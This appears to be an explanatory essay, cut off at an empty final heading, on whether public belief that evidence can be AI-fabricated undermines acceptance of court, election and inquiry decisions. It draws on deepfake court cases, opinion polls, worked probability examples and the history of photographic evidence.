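# Procedural legitimacy of institutions when citizens believe evidence can be fabricated

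## What makes a decision legitimate, and where fabricated evidence comes in

Procedural legitimacy is the legitimacy a decision gets from how officials reached it, regardless of what they decided. Courts, election authorities and public inquiries rely on it heavily because they need people to accept even decisions they dislike. Officials usually justify these decisions with evidence such as recordings, photographs or signed documents, all of which AI can now generate or alter. The results are called synthetic media, and a deepfake is synthetic media that misrepresents a real person or event. Lawyers and political scientists are now asking whether citizens who believe the evidence could have been fabricated stop accepting the decisions that rest on it.

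On 9 October 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court ruled in a case of this sort, *State v. Amyda*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the abuser's hand, which she knew as the defendant's. The police never recovered the device that made the video and could not establish the file's digital history, as the technology lawyer Evan Brown explains in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (2026). The defence asked the trial judge to exclude the video, arguing that nobody who had witnessed the events or made the recording could vouch for it, and that it was a copy of doubtful authenticity when AI produces convincing fabrications. The judge let the jury see the video, the jury convicted, and two appeal courts upheld the conviction, the Supreme Court unanimously,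 according to On Brief, a blog on Iowa's appellate courts.

The justices reasoned that the woman's detailed testimony gave a jury enough to find that the video showed what the prosecution claimed. The defence had only well-publicised examples of deepfakes from elsewhere and nothing to suggest that anyone had manipulated this recording. The ruling settles what an Iowa jury may see, but not whether the defendant's friends, or a stranger who reads about the case, will believe the video, think worse of Iowa's courts, or accept the verdict. The same person can answer these three questions differently, and researchers on legitimacy have different terms for them.

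### Legitimacy, trust and acceptance

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an institution has the right to decide and that people ought to obey it. An institution has normative legitimacy if it deserves that belief. Christensen, Himmelroos and Setälä (2019), in *A matter of life or death*, a study of Finnish attitudes to a decision on euthanasia, take their broad definition from the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, who described legitimacy as a political system's capacity to maintain the belief that its institutions are the proper ones for the society. A skilled propagandist could have legitimacy in that sense. The normative sense requires an outside standard, such as a model of liberal democracy. Christensen and colleagues expect the two to usually occur together, since a system with good features is more likely to look legitimate, but this is not guaranteed.

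Trust is narrower than legitimacy. It is the expectation that particular people or bodies will act competently and honestly. Christensen and colleagues separate the two in theory, though they are closely linked in survey data. They also draw on the political scientists Mark Warren and John Gastil, who argue that people trust different decision-makers for different reasons. People trust experts for their competence and professional norms such as impartiality, and ordinary citizens on a panel for being non-partisan people like themselves. They trust elected representatives selectively, because voters have good reason to be wary of a representative whose interests conflict with their own.

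Decision acceptance is narrower still. It is the willingness to comply with, or at least live with, a particular decision, even one that goes against you. Appealing does not count as refusal, because a person who appeals is using the procedure. The defendant in *Amyda*, for example, went through two appeals.

Al Gore's concession in December 2000 shows that a person can accept a decision while strongly disagreeing with it. Gore had sought what he regarded as a more complete and accurate count of the votes in Florida, and the US Supreme Court's ruling ended that effort. "While I strongly disagree with the court's decision, I accept it," Gore said in his speech, as CBS News reported. Senator Byron Dorgan, a Gore supporter, gave the reason more plainly the next day in a Senate speech, available on the US government's publishing site, govinfo. He said that there is a process for contesting elections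 and that the Court's actions had ended it, so he accepted them.

Neither politician claimed to distrust the Court, however. A poll is more useful for seeing whether people can distrust a court and still accept its rulings. The Marquette Law School Poll surveyed 1,043 US adults in September 2025. According to SSRS's *New Marquette Law School Poll national survey finds a continuing large majority*, 84% thought that a president must obey a Supreme Court ruling and 16% thought a president could ignore one. In the same sample, 55% believed that the Court was going out of its way to avoid rulings President Trump might refuse to obey. Even if all of the 16% were among them, at least 39% of the sample believed this about the Court and still thought presidents must obey its rulings. The share who believed the Court was avoiding such rulings was 54% in July 2026 (Marquette Law School Poll, 2026).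 The question about obedience concerned a president's duty, not the respondent's own, so it measures belief in the Court's authority, which is close to acceptance but not the same.

Procedural justice and outcome favourability are rival explanations of why people accept decisions they dislike. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of a process. Researchers following the psychologist Tom Tyler usually judge it by whether people had a voice, whether the decision-maker was neutral, whether officials treated them with respect and whether the officials' motives seemed trustworthy. Outcome favourability is how far the decision matches what a person wanted.

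Christensen and colleagues tested how much the outcome of a decision affects its perceived legitimacy in December 2017, while a committee of the Finnish parliament was holding hearings on a citizens' initiative to legalise euthanasia. They gave 1,243 people a description of the decision-making and randomly varied who took part (politicians, experts or ordinary citizens), whether the recommendation matched what the respondent wanted, and whether it came with arguments. Getting the preferred outcome mattered most. Involving experts raised perceived legitimacy, and so to some extent did involving citizens. Giving arguments did not raise it, and may even have widened the gap between people who got the outcome they wanted and those who did not. This last result casts doubt on the assumption that people accept decisions because of the reasons and evidence behind them. If reasons and evidence contribute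 little to acceptance, doubting them may not reduce it much.

### Decisions that can be wrong

The Finnish result is only a limited guide to courts, because a vote on euthanasia differs from a criminal verdict. People who disliked the recommendation were not disputing what had happened in a particular case. The philosopher John Rawls drew the relevant distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by asking whether there is a right answer independent of the procedure and whether the procedure is sure to find it.

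Perfect procedural justice has both an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. In Rawls's example of dividing a cake, if equal shares are the fair result, having the person who cuts take the last slice will produce them. Imperfect procedural justice has the independent standard but no sure way of meeting it. Rawls's example is the criminal trial, where the right result is to convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence, but a court that follows every rule may still convict an innocent person. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. When people place a series of fair bets, any resulting distribution of money is fair because the betting was fair, provided that they actually carried out the bets as agreed.

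A vote count, like a trial, can reach a wrong result. The question of which candidate ought to govern may have no answer apart from the voting, but once people have voted, each candidate has some number of valid ballots, and officials can get that number wrong. Similarly, an inquiry into a collapsed bridge makes recommendations that are matters of judgement, but it can be wrong about whether the engineers warned the ministry.

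Juries, election officials and inquiry chairs usually did not witness the facts they have to establish, so they rely on evidence. A person on the losing side has two reasons to accept the result: the procedure had the authority to decide, and it probably got the facts right. Someone who thinks the key recording is fake loses the second reason but may keep the first.

Fabricated evidence can also mislead people about whether officials followed the procedure. That is a question of fact even when the procedure is of the pure kind, which is why Rawls required that the bets actually be carried out. A fake video of poll workers stuffing a ballot box can persuade people that the count was crooked even when every total is correct.

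### From common fakes to refused decisions

Delfino, a legal scholar writing in the *Hastings Law Journal*, warns that as deepfakes improve and it becomes harder to tell what is real, juries may start to question properly admitted evidence, which may corrode the justice system. Spelled out in full and extended to elections and inquiries, the worry has five steps: a person believes that fakes are common, doubts one item of evidence, doubts that the decision was correct, doubts the institution, and refuses to accept the decision. Each step is supposed to lead to the next, but a person can stop at any of them.

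Somebody may believe that the internet is full of fakes and still believe this video, because the victim recognised the room and the tattoo. The Iowa justices in effect refused to let the defence use general doubt about online videos to cast doubt on this one without evidence about the recording itself. They were applying a rule about admissibility, and members of the public are free to be more suspicious than the rule requires.

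Doubt about one piece of evidence need not extend to the decision either, since few decisions depend on a single piece. The conviction in *Amyda* rested only partly on the video. A juror who disregarded the recording would have had a harder case to decide, but might still have voted to convict.

Gore believed that the count was incomplete but still urged Americans to respect the Court that had ended it. Anyone who understands that trials are imperfect procedures in Rawls's sense can think one verdict mistaken without concluding that the court is corrupt. The 39% in the Marquette poll show that a person can doubt an institution without denying its authority.

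The effect shrinks as people drop out at each link. Suppose, for illustration, that half the people at each link go on to the next. Of a hundred who believe that fakes are common, fifty doubt the item, twenty-five doubt the decision, twelve or thirteen doubt the institution and about six refuse to accept the decision. A researcher who measured only doubt about recordings would learn very little about how many people refuse to accept the decision. Most studies measure belief in an item of evidence or trust in an institution, but not acceptance.

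The order of the links is also uncertain. A person who already distrusts the police may doubt a video because the police produced it, and mention deepfakes only to express that distrust. US opinion of the Supreme Court shows that people can judge an institution and its decisions differently. In a July 2026 Marquette survey, 53% of adults disapproved of how the Court was doing its job, yet respondents supported its rulings in 11 of the 13 major cases they were asked about (WTMJ, 2026). Approval differed greatly by party and, among independents, by perceived partisanship. Of the independents who thought the Court often or fairly often ruled for the Trump administration, 20% approved of it, against 50% of those who thought it rarely or never did. Among Republicans, 74% approved in both groups. The rulings may shape opinion of the Court, or people who dislike the Court may notice the rulings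 that confirm their dislike. A single survey cannot show which is happening, and the same problem arises for any survey that finds doubt about recordings and distrust of courts in the same people.

### When doubt is warranted

Doubt is not always damaging. It is warranted when it responds to something that actually makes the evidence or the institution less reliable, and unwarranted otherwise, as when a person doubts a recording only because it hurts their side.

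How much to doubt a recording depends on how common fakes are among recordings of that kind and on what other evidence supports it. If a viewer thinks that one such video in twenty is fake, the odds that an uncorroborated video is genuine are 19 to 1, or 95%. If a witness then confirms details, such as a room or a tattoo, that are ten times more likely to appear in a genuine video than in a fake, the odds rise to 190 to 1, or more than 99%. If the viewer comes to think that one video in four is fake, confidence in the uncorroborated video drops to 75%, but confidence in the corroborated one drops only to about 97%. These numbers are invented, but in general a rise in fakes mostly weakens evidence that stands alone. The corroboration would be worth much less if a forger knew the victim and had photographs of the room and the tattoo, because the forger could put the same details into a fake.

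There are grounds for raising the estimate of how many fakes there are. Hany Farid, a professor who builds tools for spotting deepfakes, now finds that deepfakes evade those tools, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). OpenAI has warned that US courts may have no reliable way to detect deepfake evidence. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) notes that few cases have come to light so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because successful fakes will not appear in the count if courts cannot detect them reliably.

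Judges can also go wrong with synthetic media that is openly disclosed as artificial. At a manslaughter sentencing in Arizona, the victim's family showed an AI-generated video in which the dead man appeared to speak, believed to be a first in US courts according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. It mixed genuine footage with words of forgiveness that his sister had imagined. Although the family disclosed that the video was artificial, the judge called it genuine, took the forgiveness as coming from the victim's heart, and imposed a sentence of ten and a half years. On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals, in *State v. Horcasitas*, upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence, as Brown recounts in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (2026). The appeal judges could not determine exactly how the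 video had affected the sentence, but they found that the judge had relied on it and that this made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. Doubts about the sentencing hearing would therefore have been justified at the time, but they would not have been a reason to doubt the verdict.

People can widely accept decisions that are seriously wrong. British courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, based on shortfalls recorded by Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. The verdicts drew little public protest for years, and Parliament had to quash convictions by statute in 2024. A survey during those years might have found the public content with the courts, but that would not have shown whether the convictions were sound. A reform that makes people more willing to accept decisions without making the decisions more accurate raises perceived legitimacy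 but not normative legitimacy.

### Four views

Scholars and officials take four main positions on whether fabricated evidence undermines acceptance of official decisions. The most pessimistic is that it weakens acceptance of every decision, because once people know that fakes exist, anyone can benefit from calling genuine evidence fake (an advantage called the liar's dividend), and doubt about the evidence spreads to the institution. Others reply that institutions can handle AI fabrication as they handled earlier forgeries, through witnesses, expert examiners and rules of authentication, which require a party to show that an item is what they say it is. A third position is that fair procedure matters more when facts are uncertain, since people who cannot check the evidence can still see how officials treated both sides. The fourth is that people accept decisions when their side wins, and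 that complaints about fabricated evidence are largely excuses the losing side makes afterwards.

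## The view that fabrication weakens acceptance of every official decision

People who hold the most pessimistic view think that fakes do the most damage by weakening genuine evidence, through discounting and denial. Discounting occurs because anyone who knows that convincing fakes are easy to make has reason to give every recording less weight, including genuine ones. Denial occurs when someone incriminated by a genuine recording calls it fake and hopes that enough people will agree. Discounting can happen without anybody lying and should affect people on both sides of a decision, while denial mainly helps whichever side the evidence hurts.

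### What a recording is worth

The philosopher Don Fallis gave the best-known account of discounting. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes threaten knowledge because they reduce the amount of information that videos carry. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the argument through Fallis's example of two snakes. The coral snake is venomous, and some harmless species of king snake look much like it. The colouring is a very good sign of venom where there are no king snakes, but a poorer one where there are many, even on a real coral snake.

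The strength of evidence such as a video depends on the probability that it would exist if the event happened, divided by the probability that it would exist if the event did not happen. Multiplying the odds a person gave the event beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should give it after seeing the video.

Suppose an inquiry is investigating whether a minister took a bribe, and a video appears that seems to show it. Before the video, a citizen thought there was a 10% chance that the minister did it, which is odds of 1 to 9. The video multiplies those odds by the chance that it would appear if the minister were guilty, divided by the chance that it would appear if the minister were innocent. The first chance is 50% in this example. The second is the chance that somebody would have made and released a fake. If that is 1 in 10,000, the odds are multiplied by 5,000 and the probability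 of guilt rises to 99.8%. If it is 1 in 20, the odds are multiplied by only 10 and the probability rises to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same video can justify near-certainty for one viewer and only slightly better than even odds for another, depending on how likely each thinks a fake is.

| Chance of a fake if the event did not happen | Probability after one video | After two independent videos |
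|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 85% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 20 | 53% | 92% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 74% |
| 1 in 2 | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the video is equally likely to appear whether or not the minister is guilty, so the citizen's estimate of the chance of guilt stays at 10%. Fallis made a similar point in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), warning that videos could come to prove no more than drawings do.

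In the top rows, however, a tenfold rise in the chance of a fake, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, lowers the citizen's confidence by less than two points. This is compatible with the reply of Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, who accept that deepfakes may produce more false positives but think that the resulting threat might still be negligible. Whether it is negligible depends largely on what the citizen needs the video for. Someone who thinks that a court should convict only when guilt is at least 90% likely, and who initially puts the likelihood at 10%, can approve of a conviction on one video only if the chance of a fake is below about 1 in 160.

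The left-hand column gives the chance that somebody would have faked this particular event, which depends on who had a motive, rather than the share of all videos that are fake. Harris compares a report that a politician used a slur with a report that the politician uttered a platitude. Both are equally easy to fake, but hardly anyone would bother to fake the platitude. Trials, elections and inquiries always involve people with something to gain, which may push the chance up. But a person who hands a fake to a court has to explain where it came from and risks prosecution, and Fallis's argument alone does not show which effect is larger.

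### The citizen's own estimate

No citizen knows the true chance that a piece of evidence is fake, so each relies on their own estimate. Suppose the true chance is 1 in 10,000, but years of news stories about deepfakes have led someone to put it at 1 in 20. That person could reasonably have only 53% confidence in a video that warrants 99.8%. The extra doubt is unwarranted, but it reduces acceptance as much as warranted doubt would.

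Harris comes near this point while asking whether fakes prevent people from gaining knowledge because of how many are in circulation, because people are able to make them, or because of how likely they are to exist. To show that the number in circulation cannot be the whole answer, Harris imagines a genuine video of a politician using a slur. The politician's opponents had been about to fake such a video, and dropped the plan only when the real one surfaced. No fake ever existed, yet a viewer could easily have seen one. Harris finds the mere ability to make fakes insufficient too, partly because film-makers could already produce convincing fake footage at great expense, and settles on how likely fakes are to exist. Harris also mentions a subjective version, in which a viewer's mere belief that people can make convincing fakes is enough to do the harm, but does not pursue it. This version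 is a side issue for a philosopher studying knowledge, but it is close to the whole problem for a court that wants people to accept its verdicts, because the court can handle its evidence properly and still face a public that thinks fakes are everywhere.

### Why a second recording has to be independent

More evidence can overcome this doubt if it is independent. Two independent videos of doubtful authenticity, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, have a combined ratio of 100, which raises the citizen's estimate from 10% to about 92%. Independence here means that the second video is no more likely to exist if the first is fake.

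Suppose instead that anyone who faked one video of the minister would fake another from a different angle half the time, and that a genuine bribe would also produce a second video half the time. The second video is then equally likely whether the bribe was real or faked, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the citizen's estimate stays at 53%. More videos from the same source would not change the estimate either.

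The philosopher Regina Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, uses a 2016 case to show how independent recordings used to support each other. A reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured it. Journalists then found two videos, shot from different angles, that showed him doing it. The videos were convincing partly because nobody thought anyone could fake two matching ones overnight. Once people think somebody could, Rini argues, a person in Lewandowski's position can dismiss both.

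People who submit fake evidence to courts sometimes submit more than one piece. *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, an article by Heaton, Cleary and Navin for the US National Center for State Courts, reports that plaintiffs without a lawyer in the Californian case *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* filed both a deepfake video of a witness and a fabricated group message. The article also describes a concern of Judge Erica Yew, who sits in California. Someone could take a forged vehicle title to a county clerk, who would enter it in the official records and later issue a certified copy. A judge would then see the forgery and what looks like the government's confirmation of it, although the certified copy only reproduces the forgery.

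### The liar's dividend

The American legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) gave denial its usual name, the "liar's dividend", in *Deep Fakes*. Most of their survey of harms covers people who believe fakes, such as voters who see a damaging video of a candidate too late for anyone to debunk it. They treat the liar's dividend as a different kind of harm because the lie is a denial of something that really happened.

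A person caught on a genuine recording can make a fake that seems to contradict it, but someone may expose the fake. The person can also call the genuine recording a deepfake, which takes no skill or software. Chesney and Citron conclude that the benefit liars get from such denials, which they call the liar's dividend, grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. People who have been warned about deepfakes several times may consider an excuse that people who have never heard of them would dismiss.

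The calculation above helps to explain why. Guilty and innocent people both deny accusations, so a denial by itself should hardly change anyone's mind. Whether people believe it depends mainly on how likely they already thought a fake was. A citizen who puts the chance of a fake at 1 in 10,000 will find the minister's denial very hard to believe, while one who puts it at 1 in 20 will think the minister may well be telling the truth. Denial therefore depends on discounting, and probably increases it, since each well-publicised denial reminds people that recordings can be false. Heaton and colleagues note that defence lawyers have begun to make the same claim in court.

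When courts and election authorities warn people about deepfakes, they protect them from fakes but also make it easier to believe someone who claims a genuine recording is fake. The net effect depends on whether people learn to tell fakes from genuine recordings or only to doubt both. Chesney and Citron predict that warnings mostly produce general doubt, which is plausible given how unreliable detection now is, but they do not test this.

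### Recordings as a check on witnesses

Rini describes recordings as an "epistemic backstop" that helps to keep testimony honest. On this account, fakes would weaken testimony as well as recordings, so courts that gave recordings less weight could rely more on witnesses, as they did before recordings existed, but this would work less well than it sounds.

Sometimes a recording exposes a lie. President Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him, until he handed over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. Rini thinks that recordings matter more for preventing lies than for exposing them. People who know that somebody may have been recording have a reason to speak carefully, even if they are not especially honest. In 2017 President Trump hinted that he might have tapes of his conversations with James Comey,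 the FBI director he had just fired. When he produced none, many observers found Comey more credible, since Comey must have known that tapes could exist.

A witness who can dismiss any recording as fake has less to fear from lying. Rini expects this change to come through what she calls backstop crises, in which an apparently decisive recording appears and a public figure plausibly disowns it. Her example, written before the 2020 US election, is an audio tape that seems to show Trump colluding with Russian intelligence. She does not admire Trump and thought collusion quite possible, but says she would seriously doubt such a tape because so many people would have had a motive to fake it. Her example is the best illustration in this literature of why doubt might spread beyond the losing side.

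Rini is writing about public debate, though, and the damage in trials is likely to be smaller because witnesses face cross-examination and can go to prison for perjury. Some damage is still likely, since prosecutors sometimes need a recording to prove perjury. The loss would also be greater for people whose word courts do not readily accept. Rini points out that recordings, such as phone videos of police violence against Black Americans, have helped members of marginalised groups confront people who did not believe them.

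One objection is that people have known about doctored photographs for decades and can still establish public facts. Rini replies that video has been the check on photographs, and that nothing comparable can take its place if it loses its authority. For example, when a picture from 2019 seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist who suspected doctoring looked for the video. Rini adds that machine learning lets people produce fakes in bulk and tailor them quickly to a new dispute. Other philosophers think this argument overstates how new the problem is, including Habgood-Coote (2023) in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*.

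### From doubted evidence to doubted institutions

To extend from evidence to official decisions, the argument needs a claim about institutions. The computer scientist Emilio Ferrara supplies one in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), arguing that many official routines worked because certain things were hard to forge. A bank clerk could rely on a familiar voice, and an auditor on a receipt that looked right. When forgery is easy, these signs are no longer informative and institutions need other checks, an added burden that Ferrara calls an "epistemic tax". The paradox of the title is that as synthetic media spreads, societies "may rationally" stop giving weight to all digital evidence, including genuine evidence, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account.

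Ferrara's paper is conceptual and draws on documented cases, such as fraud by fake video call, without running experiments. It predicts more reliance on authenticated channels, slower corrections, more verification work for institutions, and more strategic denials. Others could test these predictions, but none of them is about whether people accept decisions. A court could spend twice as much on verification and keep the public's confidence because of it.

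Heaton and colleagues argue that courts' de facto legitimacy, which this literature elsewhere calls perceived legitimacy, rests on public confidence that courts decide disputes on the facts. They warn that this confidence erodes if litigants believe that a fake can win, and also if they believe that a court may wrongly throw out genuine proof as AI-generated. So a court cannot protect itself just by becoming more suspicious. Heaton and colleagues work with the courts, but they give no figures showing that confidence has fallen for this reason.

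Pessimists also seldom discuss how a general distrust of recordings could protect institutions. Chesney and Citron expect fakes to damage institutions directly, for example through a viral video of FBI agents plotting to abuse their powers. But people who have learned to discount all recordings should discount this one too, which gives the FBI some protection. Ferrara treats credulity and cynicism as alternative ways for a society to fail, but one person cannot consistently be both credulous and cynical about the same video. An institution suffers from both only if people believe the recordings that discredit it and doubt the ones that support it. Chesney and Citron do expect this, since people tend to accept what fits their existing beliefs, but then much of the damage comes from prior distrust of the institution.

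Rini mentions an episode in Gabon in which doubt about a recording helped turn people against the government. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in 2018 and stayed out of public view for months. When a video of him appeared late that year, some opponents claimed it was machine-generated, and some thought he was dead and the army was using his image to keep power. The video was probably genuine, since Bongo later reappeared, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt. His opponents already distrusted the government, and his absence gave them a reason to wonder, so the episode does not show that deepfakes caused them to reject the government. It does fit the pessimists' view in that the public had little evidence besides the video.

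### If nobody does the sum

People judge a video by who sent it, whether it fits what they already think, and how they feel about the person in it. Hardly anyone calculates the odds that it is real. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that whether people believe visual misinformation does not necessarily depend on its technical quality. If that is right, better forging tools may change people's beliefs less than Fallis's argument suggests.

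Rini replies that a general sense of doubt is enough, which she calls "a growing sense of displaced epistemic reality". After watching experts argue for weeks over a recording without settling anything, people start to wonder about the next one, even if they have never fallen for a fake or put a number on their doubt. Harris describes people who decide that telling real from fake would take too much effort and give up forming a belief. Chesney and Citron add that knowing about deepfakes gives people who want to ignore a fact an excuse to do so.

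These replies do not all support the same conclusion. People with a vague sense of doubt might not distinguish an anonymous clip from a video that the victim has corroborated, so their doubt could weaken acceptance even of decisions with strong evidence behind them. That would support the claim about every official decision better than the calculation does, since the calculation implies that acceptance of a well-supported decision barely falls. But a vague doubt may be weak, or may fade before a verdict. The convenient excuse is useful only to people who dislike the decision, so it gives the winners no reason for doubt. Researchers have run experiments on both general doubt and denials, and the two need separate tests.

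### What the view predicts

If discounting is real, confidence should fall among winners and losers alike, though by different amounts. Suppose two citizens see the video of the minister. One dislikes the minister and starts at 30%, and the other is a supporter who starts at 3%. If both put the chance of a fake at 1 in 10,000, both end above 99%, and even the supporter would probably believe an inquiry that finds against the minister. If both put it at 1 in 20, the critic ends at 81% and the supporter at 24%. Both are less confident than in the first case, and they now disagree about what happened, although neither has reasoned dishonestly.

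A widening gap in acceptance between winners and losers is poor evidence that the losers are making excuses, because honest discounting of evidence that might be fake also widens it. Winners provide a better test. If they stay just as confident in the finding after coming to think that fakes are common, discounting is not happening, and only denial is left to support the pessimists' case. Researchers would have to ask winners how sure they are that the decision was correct and whether the institution deserved to make it, because few people reject a decision they wanted.

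The step from lower confidence to lower acceptance assumes that people accept decisions largely because they believe the facts behind them. Some people have other reasons, as Gore's concession shows. If the assumption holds, acceptance should fall most where the case rests on a recording. When other evidence has already made a citizen 90% confident, seeing the video raises that confidence to about 99% even if there was a 1 in 20 chance that someone would have faked it had the event not happened, compared with almost 100% if the chance was 1 in 10,000. For a citizen who started at 10%, the same increase in the chance of fakery lowers confidence after the video from 99.8% to 53%. Trials for war crimes and other atrocities are among the most exposed, since prosecutors increasingly rely on footage that bystanders shot on their phones. Yvonne McDermott Rees, who leads a research project on such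 evidence, warns in UKRI's *Can deepfakes undermine justice?* that the mere possibility of deepfakes could sow doubt about genuine footage. Acceptance of a tax ruling that rests on bank records from several sources should fall very little.

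## The view that institutions can handle this as they handled earlier forgeries

Bank statements are easy to fake, but tax tribunals still rely on bank records because they can ask the bank for its own copy, and an employee who lied about it would risk prosecution. People who expect institutions to cope with AI fabrication think officials will likewise stop treating a video as proof in itself and will ask who made it, who has held it since and what else supports it.

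Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) make the fullest version of this case in *Deepest Fakes*, an article in the *George Washington Law Review*. They assume that AI will eventually produce "deepest fakes", which cost nothing to make and which nobody can distinguish from genuine recordings by examining them, but they argue that trials can still find facts.

### Courts and liars

Their main comparison is with lying. Witnesses have always been able to lie easily, and for centuries courts tried hard to avoid deciding which of two people under oath was lying. In a medieval ordeal, an accused person carried a hot iron for nine paces, and three days later the court inspected the burns and took infection as proof of guilt. The church withdrew its support for ordeals in 1215 and juries took over, but judges still shielded jurors from conflicting oaths. They preferred sealed documents to live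 witnesses in contract disputes, and they barred whole classes of people from testifying, including criminal defendants, both parties to a civil suit, their spouses, convicts and atheists. Legislators in Britain and America began to repeal these bans only in the 1840s.

Courts now let almost anyone testify, although research finds that people correctly tell lies from truth about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Professionals whose jobs involve detecting lies typically do little better. Diamantis and colleagues conclude that trials never depended on jurors' ability to spot a liar. Lawyers cross-examine witnesses and present evidence that contradicts them, and jurors check whether the testimony fits everything else they have heard. If these checks work for lies that look exactly like the truth, they should also work for equally convincing fake videos.

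The history is less reassuring than the conclusion drawn from it, since more than 600 years passed between the last trials by ordeal and juries that could hear both sides testify. The method is also not reliable once in place, as Diamantis and colleagues admit about cross-examination. Ordinary trial procedure failed for years to expose the faults in the Post Office's Horizon software, even though nobody had forged its records.

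### How photographs became evidence

Photographs first came to court partly as a way of exposing forgery. *Ocular Proof* (Carter, 2010), a history of photographs in British, American and Canadian courts, reports that in *Luco v. United States* (1859) the US Supreme Court compared photographs of seals and signatures and concluded that a land grant was a fake. Some judges thought the camera could not lie. In 1882, Georgia's highest court approved the use of a photograph of a murdered man's throat, saying it could not conceive of a more truthful witness than the sun. Others were warier. In a dispute in the 1860s over Sylvia Ann Howland's will, photographers testified on both sides and contradicted each other, and one lawyer dismissed the pictures as "hearsay of the sun", hearsay being a statement made out of court that the other side cannot test by cross-examination.

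People already knew in the 1860s that photographs could be faked. William Mumler sold portraits in which the ghosts of the sitter's dead relatives seemed to float overhead, and experienced photographers who watched him work could not work out how he did it. After his trial in 1869, a writer in the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" The writer feared for private reputations and for future historians, much as writers on deepfakes do now.

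Judges responded by treating a photograph like a drawing. At an English bigamy trial in 1864, Justice Willes told the jury that a photograph of the first husband was only a visible form of what the witnesses remembered. New York's Court of Appeals compared photographs to painted portraits in *Cowley v. People* (1881). Either could help a jury if a witness testified that it was a good likeness, and the other side could dispute it. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore later insisted that a picture was either "somebody's testimony" or nothing. The legal historian Mnookin explains in *Photographic Evidence* that anyone familiar with the scene could be the witness, not just the photographer. Judges could therefore use photographs without deciding whether photography was reliable, because a witness vouched for each picture.

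Automatic cameras did not fit this rule, because they often record things that no witness saw. In *United States v. Taylor* (1976), bank robbers had locked the tellers in the vault before the camera started, so nobody could swear that the film matched what they had seen. Government witnesses instead explained how the film was loaded, what triggered the camera, who handled the film afterwards and how it was developed, and the appeal judges accepted this. Under this "silent witness" theory, the recording is evidence in its own right, and the testimony concerns the equipment and the chain of custody (the record of who has held an item since its creation). A Maryland judge, Prescott, had already set out both rules in 1964, but other states adopted the second later. In 1973, North Carolina's Supreme Court first accepted photographs of fingerprints, found on a flowerpot at a burglary, as evidence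 in their own right. According to Hensley (1975), in *Photographic Evidence*, that departed from case law that had stood since 1929.

So judges admitted the new medium in a minor role and let it stand as evidence on its own only when someone could answer questions about the machine. Deepfakes are a particular problem for the silent witness theory, which works best when recordings are hard to alter. Some scholars therefore want courts to drop the theory and go back to requiring a witness who saw the event. Diamantis and colleagues think this goes too far, but they concede that courts have rarely examined closely whether someone altered a recording after it was made.

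The history also provides little evidence about public acceptance. Judges grew comfortable with photographs, but no Victorian polls measured whether the public accepted verdicts based on them.

### The "epistemic apocalypse"

Most citizens see recordings at home, with no lawyer to cross-examine anyone. Habgood-Coote deals with this wider setting and criticises what he calls the "epistemic apocalypse" narrative, in which deepfakes are unprecedented, will wreck our ability to know things, and can be fixed only by technology.

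Habgood-Coote's alternative is that we rely on photographs and videos as we rely on instruments. Somebody who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed, made and maintained it, and on the standards they work to, even without knowing who they are. A fake breaks the standards of the practice of recording, and more fakes make that practice gradually less reliable. On this view, video never gave direct access to events, so deepfakes cannot suddenly take that access away.

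He supports this with a history of fakery that is worse than most people assume. After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, Eugène Appert photographed actors posing as the Commune's supporters committing atrocities, pasted the supporters' heads onto the actors' bodies, and sold the results as prints and postcards with dates and names. In the 1930s a historian still took them for real photographs of staged events. Film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish–American War. American newspapers routinely retouched or staged their pictures, and in 1898 a photography editor wrote that everybody faked. This changed when newspaper photographers wanted the public to trust them. Reporters had already turned "fake" from a neutral term for a technique into an insult, and photographers followed them by using it against colleagues who manipulated pictures.

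Habgood-Coote found it reassuring in 2023 that most deepfakes were crude and that good ones took a lot of skill to make, but this part of the argument is now out of date. The historical evidence does not depend on it, but that evidence also suggests that new standards can take decades to settle. Appert's pictures, for example, were still misleading people long after he made them.

Diamantis and colleagues make a more serious objection. Professional standards restrain professionals, but most people who bring recordings to court are not professional photographers, have a great deal to gain, and will rarely get caught if the fake is good enough. On this account, the standards give people more reason to trust recordings made by police officers or election staff, who can lose their careers over a fake, than recordings made by the parties. But they reassure only people who trust police officers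 and election staff. Harris faces the same problem in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*. He argues that we should judge footage by its source, as we judge testimony, but admits that people can withhold trust from good sources. Widely trusted broadcasters showed the Moon landing live, and some viewers still decided that it was filmed on a set.

### What a false denial costs

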